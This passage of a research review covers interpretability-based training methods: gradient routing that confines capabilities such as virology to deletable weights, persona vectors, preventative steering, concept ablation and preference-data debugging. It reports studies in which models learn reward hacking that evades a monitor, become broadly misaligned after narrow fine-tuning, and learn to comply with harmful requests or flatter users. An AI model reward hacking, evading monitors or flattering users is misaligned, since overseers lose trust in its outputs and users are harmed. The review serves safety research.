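| Bottleneck trained from scratch | 25.6% | 9.10 | 50 | 240 |
| Bottleneck added afterwards | 47.3% | 9.52 | 14 | 29.5 |
| Concept controller | 51.1% | 7.65 | 6 | 8.3 |

The steering figure in the first row matches the one Ismail and colleagues published, and Kulkarni and colleagues say they could not reproduce that model to measure its concept accuracy, so the figures may not be directly comparable. The controller leaves the generator unchanged, so its FID is presumably close to the original's. If so, both bottlenecks reduce image quality somewhat.

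The two bottlenecks meet the causal criterion for interpretability by design, because the image depends on the concept scores. The controller does not meet it, because it is outside the path that produces the image, like a probe, yet it steered best. In this comparison, control did not require the readable parts to be on that path. A search guided by predicted concepts can get the desired prediction from a classifier without making a change that people notice, so the study's tests with human judges are an important check.

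### Sparse autoencoders in diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators replace the U-Net with a *diffusion transformer*, which treats patches of the image as tokens and has a residual stream. Researchers can therefore use the sparse autoencoders developed for language models. *SAEdit* (2025) notes that early work with sparse autoencoders in diffusion models focused on interpretability and removing concepts, while the paper uses one to make gradual edits at the level of single tokens.

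A user who wants a red dress in a generated image has to find the right feature among thousands. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds it without a written label for each feature. For every feature, the method collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different image. SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in the same space, turns the patches into vectors, and a weighted average of these vectors represents the feature. The method then picks the feature whose average best matches the text request.

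A request for "red dress" can retrieve a feature for dresses instead of one for red. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching. Having chosen a feature, they add its direction $\hat u$ to the residual stream at every position on the dress:

$$h'=h+\rho R\,\hat u,$$

where $R$ is the typical length of the vectors at that layer and denoising step. A strength of $\rho=0.15$ thus adds a vector 15% as long as a typical one.

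They tested 1,000 requests covering colour, material, texture and other attributes. The table gives results for SANA-Sprint, which makes an image in one step, and for SANA, its slower teacher model. "Gain" is the increase in similarity between the target region and the request, according to SigLIP 2. "Outside change" measures how different the rest of the image looks. Both are multiplied by 1,000. The last row uses the autoencoder with the highest gain.

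| Method | SANA-Sprint gain | SANA-Sprint outside change | SANA gain | SANA outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same noise | 37.9 | 392.8 | 39.3 | 421.1 |
| Difference from target activations | 38.8 | 147.4 | 34.8 | 219.2 |
| One retrieved feature | 33.4 | 165.6 | 30.0 | 242.0 |

The method in the middle row requires generating the desired image first and comparing its activations with the original's. Using one feature achieved 86% of that method's gain in both models without the desired image. On a third generator, Nitro-1-PixArt, the best figure was 78%. The features used for SANA came from autoencoders trained on SANA-Sprint, so directions found in one model also worked in a closely related one.

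The single feature also changed the surroundings much less than a new prompt did, partly because it was applied only inside the target region. Subtracting the object's vector raised the average gain on SANA-Sprint from 21.8 to 30.6. It also raised the gain in SANA, but it increased the change outside the region with every autoencoder. Xu and colleagues suggest that the images activating a feature show what it responds to, but not everything its direction does to the output.

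The gains are probably higher than a user would get. For each request, the researchers tried several strengths and kept the one with the highest gain. They also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result, so the score might rise for changes that people wouldn't recognise as a red dress.

The study also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately and still leave few features to choose from. One of the 150 autoencoders reproduced 99.97% of the variance in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features. Subtracting the average activation before training gave two of the three types of autoencoder 1.8 to 4.4 times as many searchable features, and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. The generators' own weights stayed fixed throughout, so the findings improve the editing of a finished model but have not yet changed how anyone trains one. The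 discovery of attention sinks, by contrast, did change training, because it led to register tokens.

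## Confining a capability to chosen weights during training

An engineer who wants to remove a language model's knowledge of virology usually has to find it first, and Guo and colleagues' experiments with facts about athletes showed how much a search can miss. The alternative is to choose before training which weights will store that knowledge, so that nobody has to search for it later. Deleting those weights should then remove it.

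### Masking the gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general method for this. Training adjusts each weight using its *gradient*, which measures how a small change in the weight would change the loss. Gradient routing alters the gradients according to the kind of data:

1. Label the examples that teach the capability.
2. On labelled examples, run the whole model but set the gradients of the general weights to zero, so that only a reserved block of weights learns.
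3. After training, keep the reserved block or delete it.

If $\theta_G$ are the general weights and $\theta_C$ the reserved ones, the simplest version of the second step is

$$\theta_G\leftarrow\theta_G-\eta\,m(x)\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_G},\qquad \theta_C\leftarrow\theta_C-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_C},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the mask $m(x)$ is 0 for labelled examples and 1 for all others.

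Suppose a model has two blocks of weights, G and C, and learns from English and Spanish text. Each block's contribution to the model's skill in each language starts at 0, and the skill is perfect when the two contributions add up to 1. In ordinary training both blocks receive the same updates, so each ends up contributing 0.5 to each language, and deleting C halves both skills. If instead Spanish text updates only C, and C is switched off during training on English, G learns all the English and C all the Spanish. Deleting C then removes Spanish and leaves English intact.

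If half the Spanish examples in the same example have no label, those update both blocks, while the labelled half update only C. C gets two updates for every one that G gets, so C ends up contributing 2/3 of the model's Spanish ability and G 1/3. Deleting C leaves that third. If the engineers had instead removed the labelled examples from the training data, the model would still have learned from the unlabelled ones, and with enough of them its Spanish ability would have reached 1.

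### Related data settles in the same place

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of these numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could rebuild 5–9, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

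In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. Increasing the value of that entry made the model write about California.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Once the reserved weights have learned something useful from labelled data, they also help predict related unlabelled data. This reduces the error on that data, so the other weights have less to learn from it, as in the two-block example.

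One test of routing aimed to remove a 28-million-parameter model's ability to predict children's stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories did. A rival design, DEMix, gives each kind of data its own part of the network and runs only one part at a time. Deleting its forest part did not have this effect unless every forest story had a label. A possible explanation is that the forest part is switched off during unlabelled forest stories, so it can't reduce the model's error on them.

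Their largest language model had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the model had also relied heavily on them for general text. They then repaired the model with a little training on general text and tried to restore its virology capability by training on two virology documents. The loss on virology text stayed 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for general text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the 0.18 figure, so the removal affected more than those words.

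### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of gradient routing that damages the rest of the model less. Cloud and colleagues had originally blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers. If an MLP has hidden activations $a$ and output $Wa$, blocking the gradient at $a$ doesn't stop $W$ from learning, because the gradient of $W$ depends only on $a$ and the gradient at the output. The block also cuts off part of the signal to earlier layers, which distorts the gradients that the remaining weights receive.

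*Selective gradient masking* computes every gradient as usual and sets those of the general weights to zero just before the update. Shilov and colleagues applied it in all layers, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons in each. They also trained the general weights to work alone:

| Training data | Reserved weights during the run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | On | Reserved only |
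| Confidently labelled as something else | Off | General only |
| Everything else | On | All |

They first removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. To measure the effect of missing labels, they compared the result with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the model after deletion predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the general weights. With data filtering the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from anything the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but this is a narrow range for predicting how large models would behave.

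The gradients partly supported absorption. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English text did, but its updates to the general weights were only slightly smaller than those from English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size, since the general weights had learned so little Spanish.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

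The main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article a topic, and articles on biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on other topics also contain some biology, so the labels missed some of it, as they would in practice. Shilov and colleagues compared masking against a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

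The table converts each model's loss into training compute. A figure of 95% means that an ordinary model could have predicted that text equally well with 95% less training compute. High figures are good in the first column and bad in the others.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
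| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the same total compute was used to train them on fewer topics. Masking carried a penalty in general knowledge, which the paper gives as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly all the biology by this measure, with much less loss in the other subjects. Whether removing the last few per cent justifies the extra loss depends on how much a model can do with what remains. Shilov and colleagues argue that this remainder matters more in the largest models, which can learn from very few examples.

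Label quality also affects the choice between filtering and masking. In further tests on Spanish with simulated classifiers, filtering matched masking only when the classifier found every Spanish example. Masking's advantage was clearest when the classifier found 40–80% of them.

To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, they retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of a subject. The RMU model recovered in 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The masked model and the model trained on strictly filtered data each needed 350 steps, and the model trained on weakly filtered data needed 325. Masking is therefore much harder to undo than this kind of unlearning, and about as hard to undo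 as filtering.

Part of that resistance could come from the masked model's slightly worse general ability. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early so that their general loss matched the masked model's, undoing the masking took about as long as undoing the weak filter. The masked model also relearned faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology knowledge was still in the model after deletion but was harder to access.

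A developer might want to keep the reserved weights for trusted users, but even before deletion, the full model in the main experiment was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Letting biology text update more of the shared weights reduced this gap to 30%, but deletion then removed slightly less of the model's biology ability.

### Several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to four subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject beside the ordinary MLP in every layer. The combined output is

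$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_i m_iE_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the ordinary MLP and is always on, and each other $m_i$ switches a module on or off. When the model reads virology text, the virology module always learns. In the main experiment, the shared weights also learned from such text about half the time. Increasing that share makes the model better at the subject but separates the subject less cleanly.

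The researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion general tokens, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. By switching its modules on or off, they got one GRAM model to closely match five models trained separately on filtered data. One of those five saw none of the four subjects, and each of the others saw only one. The GRAM model needed a fifth of the five models' total training compute.

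The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On the subjects the researchers had removed, larger models fell further behind a model trained on everything. Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. The retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it provides little evidence of what a determined attacker with more data could do.

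With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. But combining adapters made the model worse, while several routed modules worked well together. Routing also removed subjects more effectively when half the training data had no labels. In that case, GRAM's predictions on removed subjects were only as good as the ordinary model's after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and the adapters.

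Related methods divide the data differently. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) separates what a model learns from each source, such as a website or publisher, while still letting it learn from all of them jointly. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) confines repeated passages to reserved neurons, but works less well if repetitions of the same passage often have different identifiers.

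### When the labels have a blind spot

Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in reinforcement learning, where a model can earn reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Cloud and colleagues had tried something similar with an agent moving around a five-by-five grid.

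Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to Qwen3-8B and trained it on number puzzles. A monitor could detect one way of cheating but not others. When the monitor flagged an attempt, only the neurons marked for deletion learned from that attempt. The researchers also trained the model on other programming problems with those neurons switched off.

Penalising detected cheating taught the model to cheat on about 26% of attempts in a way the monitor missed. With routing, deleting the marked neurons nearly eliminated all cheating, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The same procedure without routing left cheating at about 22%. Adding a steering vector during training and removing it afterwards reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

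Absorption may have had little to do with this result. The model with all its neurons on could already earn reward through the cheating the monitor detected, so training put less pressure on it to find other kinds. Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on fixed examples, where this explanation can't apply. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples, again at random. When told to cheat, the resulting model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the comparison was unclear. Each method had only one training run. In smaller unreported experiments, the researchers didn't find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had seen.

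### Shared machinery and lost ability

Routing cannot cleanly separate two capabilities that depend on the same computation. Designing a vaccine and making a virus more dangerous both draw on molecular biology. If all of molecular biology is confined to one module, removing that module also removes the ability to design vaccines. If the general weights learn molecular biology instead, the model keeps much of the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate.

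Deletion can also remove abilities that nobody meant to confine. In Ward and colleagues' method, honest attempts at the task update both sets of neurons, so some of the skill may end up in the set marked for deletion. Training with that set switched off helps prevent this. They tested the method without that training in six small environments, and performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two.

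Better filters may narrow the advantage of routing. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with filters that remove whole articles. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead, and reports a better trade-off than document filtering without needing perfect labels. Comparing routing directly with token filtering would be more informative than testing it against document filters again.

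In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities. The experiments by Shilov's and Roland's groups instead measured how well models predict text, which is only a proxy for what someone could do with the models. Neither filtering nor confining a capability to chosen weights stops a user from putting the missing information in the prompt. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models, and Roland and colleagues didn't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

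### Knowing where but not how

With gradient routing, developers know which weights a kind of data was allowed to change, but not how those weights work. A virology module is named for the data that trained it, and it could contain facts about particular viruses, the vocabulary of research papers, or both. Its neurons may also be as polysemantic as any others, so people still have to test what the module contains.

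For some purposes, it is enough to know where a capability is located. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned a module's output up from zero, the capability returned and general performance stayed the same. Cloud and colleagues argue that controlling a few dangerous capabilities doesn't require understanding the whole network. They also suggest monitoring reserved weights to detect when a model is using a capability. A user who saw a strong activation would know that the module had contributed to an answer, but not what it had contributed.

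Knowing which weights were trained on a piece of information can also help researchers test methods that search for knowledge in ordinary models. *LACUNA* (2026) divides profiles of personal information into six groups and lets each group update only its own set of weights. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method changes the weights trained on the information it is meant to remove. They know exactly which weights each group updated, but the model may still need other weights to retrieve the information.

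## Using internal directions to shape what fine-tuning teaches

Gradient routing requires labels for the data that teaches an unwanted capability. Developers who *fine-tune* a model (train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use) often can't provide these labels because they don't know that the data teaches anything unwanted.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in response to a lifestyle question. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*, and even training on unpopular aesthetic preferences can cause it.

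*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) cites evidence that a model needs a smaller change to its weights to become harmful in general than to become harmful in only one subject. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a single rank-one adapter can be enough to make a model harmful in general. Such an adapter, like a ROME edit, adds a rank-one matrix to a layer's weights, so it changes the layer's output along only one direction. If a harmful trait depends on so few directions, researchers may be able to find them and stop fine-tuning from strengthening them.

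### A direction for a character trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. To find one for "evil", they asked a model the same questions under two *system prompts* (standing instructions that come before the user's question). One told the model to be evil and the other to be helpful. A second language model judged the answers, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect.

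As Kaczér and colleagues write it, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$e^\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_+^\ell(q_i)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_-^\ell(q_i),$$

where $h_+^\ell(q_i)$ is the average activation over the evil answer to question $q_i$, and $h_-^\ell(q_i)$ is the average over the helpful one.

An activation's position along a trait's direction indicates how strongly the model represents that trait. If fine-tuning moves activations towards "evil", for example, the model will probably behave worse. Researchers can also use the direction to screen a dataset before training, by comparing the dataset's answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the model's answers average 1 along the direction and the dataset's average 4, training would probably strengthen the trait, and a person could start by inspecting the examples with the largest differences. The comparison matters because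 some prompts, such as a question about a murder trial, might produce a high value whatever the answer.

This kind of prediction assumes that fine-tuning on one subject shifts activations similarly on prompts about other subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on unrelated evaluation prompts.

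Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, tested a related way of flagging data on OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during post-training to comply with certain harmful requests it previously refused. The company used a probe to find the examples responsible. Retraining the model without them reduced the behaviour by 63%, more than removing examples chosen with gradients or by a language model judge. Retraining with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in the same examples reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of them had the wrong answer marked as preferred.

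### Adding the trait during training

*Preventative steering*, also from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, adds the unwanted vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning:

$$\tilde h^\ell=h^\ell+\alpha e^\ell,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. After training, the developers stop adding it.

To see why this might work, suppose the training answers are easiest to predict when an activation has a value of 5 along the "evil" direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 5. If steering adds 5 during training, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the value returns to 0 when the steering stops. If steering added only 3, the weights would learn the remaining 2, and if it added 8, they would learn −3, making the finished model less inclined toward the trait than it was at the start.

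Kaczér and colleagues tested this independently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, and used a language model to judge the results. They compared preventative steering with three other defences:

- A *KL penalty* discourages the model from departing from its original predictions.
- *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and drops that prompt afterwards.
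- *Selected safe data* adds 5% of harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the original model does.

The table averages their results over the four datasets. The last column shows how often the model gave harmful answers in the subject it was trained on.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training subject |
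|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Selected safe data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Preventative steering almost eliminated emergent misalignment and made the answers more coherent, but it stopped the model from learning some of what was in the data. With the legal dataset, harmful answers on the training subject fell from 22.7% to 3.9%, while with the code dataset they hardly changed. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, since a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models wants the training to work. However, a developer who hadn't noticed the harmful legal advice in the data would welcome this effect.

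With preventative steering, the model could still learn harmless tasks by ordinary fine-tuning. The original model failed every question about texts in Faroese, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without it. With steering, the model also learned to solve algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, which it could not do under the KL penalty. Most of these scores come from single training runs, although the improvement in Faroese appeared again in repeated runs.

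Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Without intervention, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Training with an evil vector of strength 1 left accuracy at 66.0%, and strength 5, the setting used in the other experiments, lowered it to 38.3%. With inoculation prompting, accuracy rose to 91.0%.

One likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning supplies the answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce good answers itself to earn a reward. If a vector disrupts its reasoning, the model has little to learn from. Any skill it does learn may also depend on the vector, which is absent when people use the model.

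### Steering after training

Developers could instead fine-tune normally and subtract the unwanted vector whenever the model runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests a similar approach on Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty reduced the rate of misaligned answers and recovered part of the lost alignment score. Because the honesty vector came from the model before fine-tuning, this result indicates that the direction kept its meaning afterwards.

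*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning on harmless answers reduced the damaged model's misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, while steering the model by subtracting a vector reduced it by less.

Kaczér and colleagues compare their reduction of about 95% with the reduction of about 85% that Wang and colleagues got earlier by steering sparse autoencoder features after training. The two experiments used different models and data, so the gap is weak evidence that steering during training works better.

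A stronger argument for steering during training is that the finished model runs without the vector. Steering afterwards affects every answer and usually makes the model perform worse in some way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that models followed instructions less well as the steering grew stronger, whichever method was used. The title of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* suggests another risk, that steering can itself cause the misalignment it is meant to fix.

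### Removing a direction during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, or CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes unwanted directions instead of adding them. Researchers first look for directions that represent concepts the model shouldn't learn to rely on, then project them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the projection is

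$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

If $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, then $h\cdot v=3$ and the projection gives $h'=h-(h\cdot v)v=(0,4)$. Later layers receive 0 in the first entry, whatever its original value. The projection also removes the part of the gradient along $v$, so training gets no signal at that point in the network to strengthen the concept. After fine-tuning, the researchers remove the projection and the model runs normally.

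Steering by adding 2 along $v$ turns $(3,4)$ into $(5,4)$ and $(-1,4)$ into $(1,4)$, so later layers can still distinguish the two activations. Ablation turns both into $(0,4)$, which prevents fine-tuning from using differences along that direction, including any that would have been useful. Even with ablation, training could represent the same concept along another direction, or later layers could compute it again from what remains.

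Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, point out that research on CAFT, persona vectors and similar methods has mostly used small datasets built to teach a particular unwanted behaviour. Researchers using these datasets know which concept to look for, but with a large dataset they first have to find out what the data would teach a model.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

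The paper by Bhalla and colleagues, who work mainly at Goodfire, describes the method behind *Predictive Data Debugging*, which the company announced in June 2026. The method applies to preference datasets, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

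Goodfire tested the method on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models. Ai2, which develops those models, releases the whole training process, so Goodfire could change one part and compare the result with the official models.

The method first runs both answers in every pair through a model and a sparse autoencoder, and groups features that tend to be active together. It then groups pairs whose answers contain similar features, ignoring which answer contains them. For each combination of a feature group $m$ and a data group $B_k$, it computes

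$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathbb{E}_{i\in B_k}[u_{i,m}]-\mathbb{E}_{i\notin B_k}[u_{i,m}],$$

where $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more often the features appear in the preferred answer of pair $i$ than in the rejected one.

For example, suppose a refusal feature appears in 10% of preferred answers and 60% of rejected ones in pairs about fictional crimes, and in 20% of both in the other pairs. The difference is −0.5 inside the group and 0 outside it, so $\Delta=-0.5$, and the method predicts that training will make the model refuse requests about fictional crimes less often. Subtracting the average difference outside the group corrects for features that are more common in preferred answers everywhere, perhaps because those answers are longer.

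To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how its answers changed. The predictions matched the changes closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). A second version of the method, for finding effects on particular kinds of prompts, reached 0.58. They took the test prompts from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on new kinds of prompts.

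The method uncovered problems that ordinary tests could miss. In some preference pairs, the prompt framed a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. Models trained on the data became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed, even though the model had learned to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Another group of pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond, a behavior few developers would think to test for.

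Goodfire argues that its method has an advantage over asking a language model to read the dataset, because the language model has to guess what training will teach. The most useful comparison would give both methods the same data and score their predictions after training.

### From prediction to correction

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to keep a model from learning unwanted behaviors during fine-tuning: removing data, steering during training, inoculation prompting, and subtracting a concept's score from the reward. The last method trains on an internal signal, and researchers disagree about whether to do that at all. In a controlled test, the team rewrote the answers to 5% of prompts to teach the model to mention goblins, and it then did so in about half its answers. All four methods made this less common.

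The methods worked less well on real data. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, only the correction to the reward restored refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently without making the models refuse harmless requests more often. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

In their first version of steering, Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model while it trained on the preferred answers, so that the weights would have to learn more of the behaviour. Unexpectedly, adding the refusal vector after training had less effect on the model than before. Computing a new vector from the trained model reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They suggest that the model had learned to bypass the intervention, because much of the data trained it to comply.

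Adding the refusal vector while the model processed the rejected answers worked better. Many of those answers were refusals, and the vector accounted for that, so training was less likely to teach the model that refusing was bad. Developers who steer during training should therefore check that the vector still works afterwards, especially if they plan to use it to monitor or control the finished model.

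The methods also had trouble separating concepts that occur together. Trying to reduce bold text, for instance, often reduced emojis and tables too, although sparse autoencoder features affected other formatting less than most alternatives did. Goodfire can also predict more problems than it can fix. Of four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompts, including the flattery about physics, only invented web links fell by a statistically reliable amount, and even those stayed above their level before DPO.

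### Would a prompt work as well?

Someone who can name a trait they want or don't want in a model can also describe it in a prompt. Wu and colleagues compared prompting with steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0.

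The table also shows how well most of the methods detected concepts in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues developed ReFT-r1 to learn one direction for both purposes.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

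A persona vector is a difference of averages, and in this benchmark vectors of this kind were excellent at detecting a concept but much worse than prompts at producing it. This result favours using persona vectors to screen training data. But many of the benchmark's concepts concern particular words or subjects, so the scores may not apply to character traits such as sycophancy.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders because the features had poor labels. They labelled features with the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. On several subjects, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score. It still fell short of prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen think steering is less useful in production because it damages the model.

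These results concern steering a finished model. During training, a prompt is instead used to account for a trait in answers already written. A vector did this much better than a prompt in Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. Inoculation prompting worked better in their 32-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, and prompting was also more effective in the larger model in *AxBench*. The advantage of vectors may therefore shrink as models improve at following instructions.

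Inoculation prompting is also simpler to adopt because it doesn't require access to activations. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that it is already used in frontier deployments. Goodfire has built its data tools into Silico, its platform for designing models, and offers early access to developers.

However, inoculation can leave the trait in the model. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* describes models that behave badly again when a system prompt resembles the one from training. Preventative steering might leave a similar weakness. Researchers could test for it by adding the vector back to the fine-tuned model and comparing its behaviour with the original model's under the same steering.

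## Rewarding a model by what its activations show

Goodfire's data tools predict what a model would learn from a whole dataset. The company also wants to predict what the model would learn from each example during training, and to let developers choose which parts of that the model learns. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, set out this plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026 and called it *intentional design*.

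### Mathematics in pirate speech

McGrath's example is a text in which a model does simple mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time, and ordinary training cannot teach one without the other.

To see what a text would teach, Goodfire runs it through the model and a sparse autoencoder, then computes a score for each feature $j$:

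$$a_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_{t,j}\,(d_j\cdot g_t).$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $d_j$ is its direction, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If a pirate feature has strength 2 at a token where $d_j\cdot g_t=-0.3$, that token contributes −0.6 to the sum. A negative score means strengthening the feature would make the text easier to predict, so training tends to strengthen it.

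Labeling each feature turns the scores into a list that people can read. For the pirate text, the list also included encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with mathematics. A developer could discard the pirate features' part of the update, or reverse it so that the model learned from pirate texts *not* to talk that way. McGrath also imagines a language model making these choices for every example, guided by a written constitution.

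He concedes that there are easier ways to deal with pirate speech, such as training on pairs of answers with and without it, but his approach needs no extra data.

Projecting a feature's direction out of the gradient is the obvious way to discard the feature, but McGrath says this eventually fails, because pirate speech still fits the data and the model learns another way to express it. Suppose later layers measure pirate speech as 0.8 times the first entry of an activation plus 0.6 times the second, and fitting the training text requires a total of 5. If the projection blocks all changes to the first entry, training can still reach that total by raising the second to about 8.3, since $0.6\times8.3\approx5$.

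McGrath lists preventative steering, concept ablation, gradient routing and *Patterning* among his inspirations, and describes the general principle as not fighting gradient descent. Preventative steering fits this principle, but concept ablation seems to fit it less well, since it also blocks a direction that the data may favour. McGrath says some algorithms can select parts of an update without this problem, but he doesn't explain how one would work on the pirate text.

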